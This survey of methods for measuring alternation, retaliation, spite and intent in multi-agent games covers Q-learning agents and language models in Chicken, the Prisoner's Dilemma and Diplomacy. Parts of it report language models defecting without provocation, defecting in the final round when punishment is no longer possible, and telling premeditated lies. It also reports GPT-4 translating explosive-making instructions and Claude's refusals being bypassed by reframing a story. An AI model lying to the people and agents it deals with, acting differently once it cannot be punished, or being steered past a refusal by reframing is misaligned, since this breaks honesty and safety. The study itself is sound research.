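With more than two agents, there are many more ways to share access unevenly. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) study groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 agents that compete for one prize. They picture the agents as bear cubs and the prize as a jar of honey. At each step, every agent either moves closer to the jar or stays put, and reaching it takes two moves. The episode ends when at least one agent arrives.

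An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several but not all agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed reward of 100/n in one version and 100/n² in another, where n is the size of the group. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

Each agent used Q-learning with its own table of estimates. Some agents saw only everyone's current position, while others also remembered who had won the last episode. Training lasted from 1,000 episodes for pairs to about 385,000 for groups of ten.

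The researchers' reference point is perfect alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes. To measure how close a group comes to this, they slide a window of n episodes along the record, score each window, and average the scores. Two of their six metrics are

EALT = (w × f) / n²

CALT = [Σ(n − Y) / (n(n − 1))] × (f/τ)².

Here w is the number of episodes in the window with a sole winner, f is the number of different agents that reached the jar, and τ is the total number of arrivals. Y is the number of agents that arrived in a given episode, and the sum runs over the episodes in the window. The first part of CALT penalises ties, and the second penalises repeat visits by the same agents.

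These are the scores for some possible windows with three agents:

| Who reached the jar in three episodes | EALT | CALT |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 1 | 1 |
| B, then C, then A and B together | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| A every time | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| A and B together every time | 0 | 0.06 |
| All three together every time | 0 | 0 |

With n agents, permanent monopoly by one agent has an EALT of 1/n and a CALT of 1/n². The window covers only n episodes, so long blocks of control get almost the same score as permanent monopoly. For two agents, CALT is 0.25 if A always wins and 0.26 if A wins 50 episodes and B wins the next 50. Each agent's total number of wins would distinguish these two cases.

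### Below random play

The learning agents alternated less well than agents that moved at random, even though their rewards often looked fair. With five agents that remembered the last winner, for example, reward fairness (the lowest total reward divided by the highest) was 0.96. The table gives scores for agents with memory.

| Agents | CALT, learned | CALT, random | EALT, learned | EALT, random |
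|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | 0.513 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | 0.203 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | 0.099 | 0.410 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.109 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 0.166 | 0.183 |

On CALT, these agents fell short of random play by between 34 per cent (two agents) and 74 per cent (five agents). On EALT, the largest shortfall was 92 per cent, for groups of ten without memory. The only exception was groups of ten with memory, which beat random play by 5 to 7 per cent on a squared version of EALT.

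Two agents that move at random, without coordinating at all, have an efficiency of 0.82, a fairness of 0.97 and a CALT of 0.49. Without this baseline, the efficiency and fairness scores could be mistaken for signs of successful cooperation, and the CALT score could be read as "halfway to perfect".

We can work out this baseline by hand. When two agents each move with probability one half at every step, they tie in 18.5 per cent of episodes, and each wins alone in 40.7 per cent. A window of two episodes can then take four forms:

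| Two consecutive episodes | Probability | CALT |
|---|---|---|
| Different sole winners | 0.332 | 1 |
| Same sole winner twice | 0.332 | 0.25 |
| One tie, one sole winner | 0.302 | 0.22 |
| Two ties | 0.034 | 0 |

Multiplying and adding gives 0.48, close to the 0.486 that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured over 10,000 episodes.

The baseline also changes with group size. A CALT of 0.11 is exactly what we would expect from ten random agents, but it would be very low for two. Dividing by the baseline helps, though it can exaggerate small differences when the baseline is itself close to zero. The researchers therefore also report a coordination score:

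coordination score = (learned − random) / (1 − random).

For ten agents with memory, CALT is 57 per cent lower than under random play, but the coordination score is only −7 per cent. The difference is small on the coordination score's scale because the learned and random groups are both very far from perfect alternation.

Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that fixed policies don't have to fall below the random baseline, since they can produce perfect alternation. They add that agents could represent this alternation with or without memory. That is hard to accept for agents that see only positions, because every episode starts from the same positions. With fixed policies and no randomness, these agents would replay the same episode forever, and only exploration or further learning could change the winner. The shortfall of 92 per cent comes from these agents, so it partly reflects what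 they could observe. The results for agents with memory are better evidence of a failure to learn.

The researchers used a single set of learning parameters and describe the results as one documented failure rather than a general judgment of Q-learning. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table, did about as badly in a check with three agents.

### Low alternation is not the same as monopoly

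The results for three agents with memory suggest that collisions caused the low scores. The learned EALT was only 0.203, whereas a single agent that won every episode would give 0.33. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to persistent concentration of access to the jar.

A window can include a sole winner only if at least one agent reaches the jar, so f is at least 1 whenever w is above zero. The share of episodes with a sole winner is therefore at most n × EALT, which is 3 × 0.203, or 61 per cent. In the remaining episodes, at least 39 per cent of the total, several agents arrived together or none arrived. Random agents have a sole winner more often, in 68 per cent of episodes.

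The win counts are also evidence against monopoly. In this group, the agent with the fewest sole wins had 99 per cent as many as the agent with the most. Reward fairness was only 0.64 when the reward for a tie was 100/n, but the paper attributes this to one agent that took part in fewer ties, though it won alone about as often as the others.

High fairness doesn't rule out monopoly. The fairness ratios include only agents with at least one win, because otherwise a single agent with no wins would bring the ratio to zero. If two agents in a group of ten share all the wins equally and the other eight never win, fairness is 1. Diagnosing a low alternation score therefore requires each agent's number of sole wins, including zeros, and the share of episodes that end in a tie.

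### Pressing first and pressing back

Alternation metrics show whether access rotates, but not how one agent responds to another. For two agents, we can split A's presses according to what B did in the round before:

u = share of rounds in which A presses after B yielded

v = share of rounds in which A presses after B pressed.

Judging only by the last round, pressing after the other agent yielded is unprovoked aggression, and pressing after it pressed is retaliation. Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference v − u reciprocity. We need both numbers because an agent that always presses has a v of 1 whatever the other agent does.

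Suppose A yields in the first round and then copies B's last move. Over ten rounds, B presses in rounds 1, 4, 5 and 9, so A presses in rounds 2, 5, 6 and 10.

| | A (copies B) | B |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Presses after the other yielded | 0 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Presses after the other pressed | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Both agents have the same aggressiveness and their rapport is zero, but A never pressed without provocation. B did so three times, not counting its press in round 1, which had no earlier round to respond to. However long the record is, the copying agent's total can differ from its opponent's by at most one press, so counting presses cannot show which agent was only responding.

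These two shares also distinguish the three records from the start of this section without using windows. Under strict alternation, u is 0 and v is 1 for both agents. In the long blocks, u is almost 1 and v almost 0, because each agent keeps pressing while the other yields and stops once the other presses. For the coin-tossers, both shares are about 0.5.

Strict alternation looks the same as mutual retaliation, because each agent presses right after the other does. Whether it counts as turn-taking or retaliation depends on the game. In Chicken, alternation is the best the two agents can do together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, it earns each agent an average of 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. A single accidental defection would lock two tit-for-tat players into this sequence.

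### Niceness, forgiveness and retaliation

Researchers who study language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma use similar measures under more familiar names. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. They measured three traits:

- niceness: how often a player cooperates in the first round
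- forgiveness: how often it cooperates right after the opponent defects
- retaliation: how often it defects right after the opponent defects.

After an opponent defects, a player must either cooperate or defect, so the rates of forgiveness and retaliation should add up to 100 per cent, and either can be calculated from the other. Neither rate counts unprovoked defection.

Singh and colleagues conclude that language models are nice, retaliate when provoked, and are generous, like the best classical strategies. The evidence is thin, because their table of trait scores lists classical strategies but no language models. Some of its entries also don't fit the definitions. The random strategy has 43.3 per cent forgiveness and 37.6 per cent retaliation, which add up to only 81 per cent. Always defecting and tit for tat both score 100 per cent for retaliation, although always defecting ignores the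 opponent's moves.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had already used a fuller set of measures. They call a player nice in a game if it is not the first to defect. An agent that cooperates in round 1 and defects without provocation in round 2 is nice by Singh and colleagues' definition but not by Fontana and colleagues'. Their forgiveness score also drops when the player keeps defecting after the opponent has gone back to cooperating. Their "troublemaking" score, which is the same as u, is the share of the opponent's cooperative moves that the player answers with a defection. They also count a defection in the first round as unprovoked.

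Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5, all now old models, played games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The same scores for a player that chose at random served as a baseline. All three models were usually nice. But against opponents that defected often, they retaliated often, seldom forgave, and frequently defected without provocation. Llama3 still defected without provocation against more cooperative opponents, unless they always cooperated.

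Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 more recent models and found cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso also measures how often a model cooperates after its opponent cooperates and after its opponent defects, which are 1 − u and 1 − v in our notation. In every round, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 2.7 per cent of games, so its retaliation rate would be close to 100 per cent even if it never responded to its opponent.

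Averaging these shares over a game can hide when the defections happen. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9 but never in round 10, the last round, when its opponent could no longer punish it. If two players cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the defector's u is 1/9, or 0.11. A player that defected once by accident in round 4 could have the same score.

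### How far back to look

The Grim strategy shows how a model can be both nice and troublemaking. It cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. In a 100-round game against an opponent that cooperates at random 70 per cent of the time, Grim defects after about 97 per cent of the opponent's cooperative moves. These defections all count as unprovoked if we look back only one round, even though Grim never defects first. Of the classical strategies that Fontana and colleagues compared with Llama3, Grim fitted its play best, so much of Llama3's "unprovoked" defection may have been a response to something many rounds earlier.

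The same issue affects tests of forgiveness. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with an agent that defects once and then always cooperates, so a one-round measure can record retaliation only once. Counting the rounds before GPT-4 cooperates again is more informative. Fontana and colleagues summarise the study as showing that language models can be "particularly unforgiving".

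A single test defection can therefore distort the record of who attacked whom. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini models experimented with defection more readily than the others, and Grim punished them severely for it. If a model defects once against Grim and then cooperates for 20 rounds, a measure that looks back only one round counts one unprovoked defection by the model and about 20 by Grim.

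Looking further back solves this but creates another problem. Suppose B presses at random in 40 per cent of rounds, and we count A's press as provoked if B pressed at least once in the previous five rounds. The chance that B did so is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent, so nearly all of A's presses will seem provoked. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling B's moves and recomputing A's scores. If A responds to B, the difference between A's provoked and unprovoked pressing should be larger in the original record than in the shuffled ones.

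The right lag also depends on how quickly an agent can respond. Rachum and colleagues' agents can respond only through policy updates, so any retaliation would appear from one update to the next, and their u and v measured between successive rounds should be equal apart from chance. For an agent that learns after every round, we could compare several lags to see which shows the strongest response.

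If the record begins too late, we can't tell who started a conflict, whatever lag we choose. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents yield to each other for nine rounds, and A then presses by accident in round 10. B presses in round 11, A in round 12, and so on. In the full record, A made the only unprovoked press. If the record starts in round 11, B appears to have started the conflict. If both agents press for the first time in the same round, we should count both as starting the conflict, because neither was provoked.

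## Circumstances and intent

Even a complete record of who pressed first and who pressed back leaves open why an agent pressed. Suppose A and B play 1,000 rounds of Chicken with payoffs of 5, 0, −2 and −10. A plays hawk in 80 per cent of rounds and B always yields. A could be

- seeking reward, since pressing earns it 5 against B and yielding earns it 0
- protecting itself, by discouraging B from pressing later
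- trying to lower B's payoff
- exploring at random
- repeating a habit it learned earlier, against other opponents that yielded
- following a prompt, if A is a language model and someone instructed it to press about four times in five.

Self-protection is a less natural explanation for aggression in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, yielding is the safer move in any single round, so pressing protects an agent only if it makes the other agent less likely to press in future rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting protects an agent immediately.

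Random exploration alone can't explain this record, because it would produce hawk only about 50 per cent of the time. It could explain a high share of hawk in a short record, since an agent that chooses by coin toss plays hawk in at least eight of ten rounds about one time in 18.

The remaining explanations can fit equally well. Suppose a reward-seeking agent picks hawk, its preferred action, in 60 per cent of rounds and chooses at random between its two actions in the other 40 per cent. It plays hawk with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. An agent that wants to hurt B and explores just as much plays hawk with the same probability, as does a language model that follows its prompt. For all three, the probability of a record with h hawk moves in n rounds is 0.8ʰ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ʰ, so neither a longer record nor any statistic calculated from it can distinguish them.

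### Changing the circumstances

To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the game and see whether A changes with it. Leibo and colleagues did something like this when they varied how quickly apples grew back in Gathering. For the Chicken record, five changes are useful:

- Make pressing unprofitable, by cutting A's payoff for pressing against a yielder from 5 to −1. B still gets −2.
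- Make yielding safe, by raising A's payoff for yielding to a presser from −2 to 0.
- Replace B with an opponent that always presses.
- Hide the agents' identities from each other.
- Rename the actions, for example from "hawk" and "dove" to "J" and "F".

The table gives what each explanation predicts for A's pressing.

| Explanation | Pressing unprofitable | Yielding safe | Opponent always presses | Identities hidden | Actions renamed |
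|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | stops | continues | stops | depends on the average opponent | no change |
| Self-protection | may continue | stops | stops if it doesn't deter | falls | no change |
| Lowering B's payoff | continues if the wish is strong | continues | continues if the wish is strong | falls if aimed only at B | no change |
| Random exploration | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |
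| Habit | no change at first | no change at first | no change at first | no change if it applies to everyone | may change |
| Prompt | depends on the wording | depends on the wording | depends on the wording | depends on the wording | may change |

No single column separates all six. Switching off exploration or deleting the prompt would test those two explanations more directly.

The "if the wish is strong" entries matter because a mildly hostile agent can look like a reward seeker. Suppose A values its own payoff plus λ times B's, where a negative λ means that A wants B to lose. If A loses 1 point and B loses 2 when A presses, A presses only if −1 − 2λ > 0, which means λ < −0.5. Reducing A's loss to 0.1 points would reveal any λ below −0.05. Against an opponent that always presses, A keeps fighting only if λ is below about −0.53.

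The timing of the measurement also matters. The agents of Rachum and colleagues observe only their opponent's number, not the payoff table, so they would keep pressing for a while after the payoffs changed. A's behaviour immediately after the change shows what its current policy responds to, while its behaviour after more training shows what the new rewards encourage. If B is also learning, researchers should freeze B's policy, as in the tests of opponent shaping, so that A isn't reacting to B's adjustment.

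Hiding identities makes two separate changes. A can no longer recognise B and single it out, which is what happened when Rachum and colleagues blurred the opponent's number. B can also no longer recognise A, so a reputation for pressing is useless to A. Hiding one identity at a time would show whether A's pressing depends on a particular target or on A's own reputation.

### When does an agent intend an outcome?

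*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

When A plays hawk and B yields, A gains 5 points and B loses 2. If A cares only about its own payoff, it intends the gain, because it would have no reason to play hawk without it. A would play hawk whether or not B lost anything, so B's loss is a side effect, even if A was certain it would happen.

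The simple test of intent fails when an agent has two motives and either would be enough for it to act. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and values each death equally. He would have planted it for either death alone, so by the simple test he intended neither. The same problem arises for an agent that maximises the gap between its own payoff and B's (λ = −1). It values its own gain at 5 and B's loss at 2, and would press for either alone.

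Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider sets of outcomes. They ask what would happen if certain effects of hawk were guaranteed even when A played dove. If dove then becomes at least as good as hawk, and no smaller set of guarantees achieves this, A intends every outcome in the set. The table shows the value of each action to two kinds of agent.

| Guaranteed whatever A does | Own payoff only: hawk, dove | Gap maximiser: hawk, dove |
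|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 0 | 7, 0 |
| A's gain | 5, 5 | 7, 5 |
| B's loss | 5, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Both | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

The agent that cares only about its own payoff intends its gain. The gap maximiser intends both its gain and B's loss.

This definition gives a yes or no answer, which can exaggerate a trivial motive. With λ = −0.01, hawk is worth 5.02 to A, while dove with A's gain guaranteed is worth 5, so A counts as intending B's loss. If playing hawk also took 0.05 points' worth of effort, it would be worth 4.97, less than dove with the guaranteed gain, and B's loss would again count as a side effect.

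Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. In another of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Chicken has only one alternative to hawk, but an agent that fires its beam in Gathering could have stood still or walked towards an apple, and comparing firing with each of these may give different answers.

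Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition to cover particular outcomes in particular circumstances. In their example, a video recommendation algorithm earns a reward when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app open, which the algorithm can't influence. The earlier definition could count this lucky result as intended, but theirs doesn't. Under their definition, a reward seeker that presses and unexpectedly meets another presser did not intend the crash it helped cause, because guaranteeing the crash would not have made dove any more attractive.

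### Testing intent from behaviour

These definitions refer to an agent's beliefs and preferences, which researchers usually can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test. They change the environment so that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, and if the agent then behaves differently, they count the outcome as intended.

They apply the test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent continued to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course. Both agents were rewarded for reaching the coin during training, so we can't infer an agent's intention from its training reward.

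To test why agent A plays hawk, researchers could take 2 points from B in every round whatever A does and, in a separate test, give A its 5 points even when it yields. An agent that plays hawk only for reward should stop when its own gain is guaranteed. If gaining points and making B lose them are each enough to motivate A, it would keep playing hawk under either guarantee alone and stop only when both apply, so testing one outcome at a time would miss its intentions.

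This requires much more access than a log of past rounds provides. Researchers must be able to run A again, control the payoffs, and ensure that A can notice a change in them, either from the rules or through further training. Applying the original definition directly would also require knowing A's preferences, A's beliefs about what B will do, and the actions A could have taken.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent always makes the best choice after any change to the environment, and changes its behaviour only for a strictly better result. Learning agents that are still exploring don't meet these conditions. Agents that act from habit don't meet them either. Such an agent would press no matter what outcome the researchers guaranteed, so it would appear to intend nothing.

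Another difficulty with language models is that changing the prompt can change more than the outcome. When a user described a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised the user to call for help and not self-treat. When also told that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help, which is plausible.

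But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The same reasoning implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A similar problem could arise in Chicken, because telling a model that its opponent will lose 2 points regardless also draws attention to the opponent's losses. A control prompt could mention those losses without guaranteeing them.

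### Fitting a weight on the other agent's payoff

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake, so an agent that hurts another agent only to make it yield later is not spiteful by this definition.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) represent an agent's concern for others with the same weight λ as above. In larger groups, they multiply λ by the average of the other agents' rewards. An agent with λ = 1 values others' rewards as much as its own, one with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = −1 values others' losses as much as its own gains.

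Researchers infer λ by finding the value that best explains an agent's choices. The Chicken record hardly narrows it down. Against a yielding B, hawk is worth 5 − 2λ and dove is worth 0, so hawk is better for any λ below 2.5, and even an agent that valued B's payoff twice as much as its own would play it.

The fact that A presses in only 80 per cent of rounds doesn't settle the matter. Suppose A chooses hawk with probability

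1 / (1 + e^(−βD)),

where D is hawk's value minus dove's, and β measures how consistently A picks the better action. A value of 80 per cent requires β(5 − 2λ) = 1.39. This is one equation with two unknowns, so every λ below 2.5 has a β that fits. The table shows how four of these combinations would behave against another opponent.

| λ | β | Hawk against an opponent that always yields | Hawk against an opponent that always presses |
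|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 80% | under 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.28 | 80% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0.23 | 80% | 47% |
| −1 | 0.20 | 80% | 80% |

Testing against a second opponent reveals differences between agents that did not show against the first. This assumes that A has had time to adapt to each opponent and that λ and β stay the same.

It also assumes that we know A's own rewards. If we don't, we can mistake an agent that likes pressing for a spiteful one. An agent with λ = 0 that gets 2 extra points of satisfaction from playing hawk would value hawk at 7 against a yielder, as the gap maximiser does.

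Villin and Dimitrakakis study this harder problem, in which researchers must infer both λ and each agent's own rewards. They show that observing a single group generally leaves several sets of rewards possible, even when λ is known. Observing each agent in two groups can determine its rewards up to a constant, if the groups affect its situation in sufficiently different ways. Adding one agent can be enough to form these groups. For example, with three agents and a two-player game, researchers can observe A with B, A with C, and B with C.

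When the researchers tried to build more altruistic agents using estimates that mixed up selfish rewards and concern for others, the resulting policies could be adversarial.

Their model assumes that agents know one another's rewards and that λ is the same towards everyone. An agent that is spiteful only towards B would violate the second assumption, as would one that becomes spiteful only after provocation, which Macé and colleagues' definition allows. To check whether provocation changes λ, researchers could fit it separately to the rounds after B yielded and the rounds after B pressed, just as they calculate separate rates for unprovoked aggression and retaliation.

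Macé and colleagues also explain why spite should make conflicts worse. A spiteful agent gains more from winning and is less deterred by a damaging fight, because the fight also hurts its opponent. For example, a crash is no net loss to the gap maximiser.

Selecting agents on relative performance could produce spite. In a two-player game, rewarding an agent for the difference between its score and its opponent's is the same as training it with a weight of λ = −1 on the opponent's score. To judge whether an agent is likely to be spiteful, researchers should therefore check how its developers chose between versions of it, as well as how it plays.

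### Hostility in Diplomacy

Another approach infers hostility from how two players' fortunes move together. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) tests it on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. The paper uses the version without messages, so players can signal only through their moves.

Researchers simulated play many times from a given position and estimated how well each player did in each simulation. They then calculated the correlation between the results of every pair of players. A strong negative correlation means one player tends to do well when the other does badly, which they interpreted as hostility.

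As a test of the method, a strong player and an intermediate player picked up to two enemies and two friends on each of 30 boards. Each ranking was scored by how near the top it placed these choices, with 1 as a perfect score. Random rankings and rankings by number of territories owned served as baselines.

| Human choices | Random | Territories owned | Correlation method | Other human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
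| Strong player, enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Strong player, friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Intermediate player, enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Intermediate player, friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The correlation method beat both simple rankings every time. It was clearly less accurate than the other human for the strong player's choices, but more accurate for the intermediate player's friends. With two annotators and 30 boards, small differences don't mean much. The random scores are also above 0.5, so a score of 0.66 is less impressive than it may seem.

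In the test, the method's results often matched people's judgments about who is an enemy. There was no independent measure of intent, so the test can't establish whether the method or the people were right about what the players intend. A correlation is also the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish an aggressor from its victim.

In the Chicken record, every round gives A and B either 5 and −2 or 0 and 0. The correlation between their payoffs is therefore −1, whether A is greedy, spiteful or acting from habit. Two agents that fight in half the rounds and both yield in the rest would have a correlation of +1, and so would look perfectly friendly.

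### When we know the instruction

Language models offer a useful check because researchers can instruct them to be aggressive and observe the resulting play. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 of each for every model and style of prompt. They had ChatGPT-4o turn the strategies into code, then ran them in matches of 1,000 rounds.

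The table shows how often ChatGPT-4o's strategies cooperated under the basic prompt.

| Instruction | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The aggressive instruction clearly worked. But the three instructions are hard to tell apart from matches against aggressive opponents alone. The cooperative strategies defected in 63 per cent of those rounds, only 7 percentage points less than the aggressive ones. Among themselves, cooperative and neutral strategies both cooperated almost all the time, so we can't tell from their play which instruction they came from.

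Because the strategies are written out, researchers can look for motives in the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compared their own running score with the opponent's, while ChatGPT-4o's did not. The aim of this comparison might be to stay ahead, but it could also be to detect exploitation. Changing a strategy's response to a small deficit would help distinguish the two.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues moved the story to commercial engineering, although the situation was otherwise similar.

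### Strategy labels are not motives

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) try to infer what they call "behavioural intentions". They generated games between four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and Pavlov), sometimes with 5 per cent of moves altered at random, and trained classifiers to recognise the strategies. They then applied the best classifier to ten-round games between language models.

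They use "intention" to mean a rule that turns the history of play into the next action, and they write that the models' behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals". The classifier therefore identifies how an agent plays, but agents with different motives can get the same label. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting in a single round is best for any agent with λ, the weight it puts on its opponent's payoff, below 0.25, so "always defect" could describe a selfish agent, a spiteful one, or one that cares slightly about its opponent.

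The labels can be ambiguous even as descriptions of play. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, the record fits the strategies always cooperate, tit for tat and Pavlov equally well.

They also ran the same games in English and Vietnamese, a change of circumstances similar to renaming the actions. They found that the language sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did. Payoffs alone can't explain that.

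### What models give as their reasons

Language models can also state reasons for their moves, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) analyses these reasons separately from the moves. In each period, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet or Gemini chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The payoffs had the same ranking as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each version of the game had 80 runs, 20 for each model.

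| Version | Games ending in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known length of ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, but when the agents knew the game's length, every one of its games ended in an attack. Its restraint depended on not knowing when the game would end, which the basic game alone would not have shown.

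Provocation can't explain most of the attacks. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 came in the first period, before any player had acted. Greed could explain them, because attacking gives the best result against a peaceful opponent. So could self-protection, because attacking avoids the worst result against an attacker. Raising the payoff for being attacked would help distinguish the two motives, but Chupilkin did not vary the payoffs.

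Chupilkin sorted the agents' private explanations into categories by searching for recurring phrases. In the basic game, 27.9 per cent were about precaution or striking first, and 50.8 per cent were about cooperating because the game might continue. When agents knew how long the game would last, 27.3 per cent of explanations involved reasoning backwards from the last period, compared with 1.2 per cent in the basic game. No category covered spite, so a spiteful explanation would probably have been counted as "other".

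These percentages are shares of explanations, not of attacks. If each agent left one explanation per period, a peaceful game of ten periods produced 20 explanations, and a game that ended in the first period produced two. On that assumption, 560 of the 666 explanations in the basic version came from its 28 peaceful games, and only 106 came from games that ended in an attack. About 186 explanations were precautionary, so at least 80 of these must have accompanied a decision not to attack.

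Chupilkin warns that the explanations are generated text and don't give direct access to a model's mental state. The order of the output is another reason for caution. The instructions asked for an action, a message and then the reasoning, so a model that followed that order gave its action before it wrote the explanation.

### Planned lies

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking agents for a private plan before they act. Agents in groups of five wrote their plans, announced what they would do, and then acted. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 in six games of ten rounds each.

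They call a broken announcement premeditated if the private plan already differed from what the agent announced:

premeditation rate = (broken announcements that the plan already contradicted) / (all broken announcements).

In the conditions with the most lying, more than 90 per cent of broken announcements were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where everyone loses unless one agent volunteers to give up some of its own payoff. Only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements in that game were premeditated.

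The formula is looser than the researchers' description, which also requires the final action to match the plan. If an agent plans to contribute nothing, announces 5 tokens and then contributes 3, it has told a premeditated lie under the formula but not under the description. In games with only two actions, the two give the same result.

How often a model lied depended heavily on the game. Claude-Opus-4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9 per cent in another. Lying also didn't always mean aggression, since a model could frequently plan to lie and still cooperate. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill, and each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements and GPT-5.2 96.7 per cent. But Llama-4-Maverick's agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 each, while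 GPT-5.2's agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 each.

Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation, because the written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action. A plan written before the action can at least be checked against what the agent then does. To test whether the plan influences the action, researchers could replace it with a different one before the agent acts. If the action doesn't change, the plan was probably not its cause.

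### Models that recognise the game

A language model may also play as it does because its training data described the game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make this objection to a study in which groups of models appeared to develop shared conventions spontaneously. They gave a description of that study's game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Many also predicted how the whole group would end up.

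Researchers have concluded that we can't tell whether a convention is newly formed or a model is reproducing published results. The same problem applies to aggression. A model might defect to get the higher payoff, or because its training data contain many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting is the rational choice.

The experiment doesn't show that recognition caused the original behaviour, though. Asking a model whether a game reminds it of a theory encourages it to look for one, which it may not do when it is just playing.

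Disguising the game is unlikely to stop models from recognising it. Willis and colleagues presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as, for example, a trade negotiation and avoided game-theory terms, but the models still wrote typical game-theory strategies. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, though they admit that one both new and relevant to human behaviour is hard to find.

A simpler check would keep the familiar description of the Prisoner's Dilemma and change one payoff. If defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 5, cooperating is better against an opponent that always cooperates, because it earns 3. A model that works from the payoffs should then cooperate. One that still defects may be relying on training text about the original game, although spite would also explain it, because defecting lowers the opponent's payoff by 3 points and the model's by only 1.
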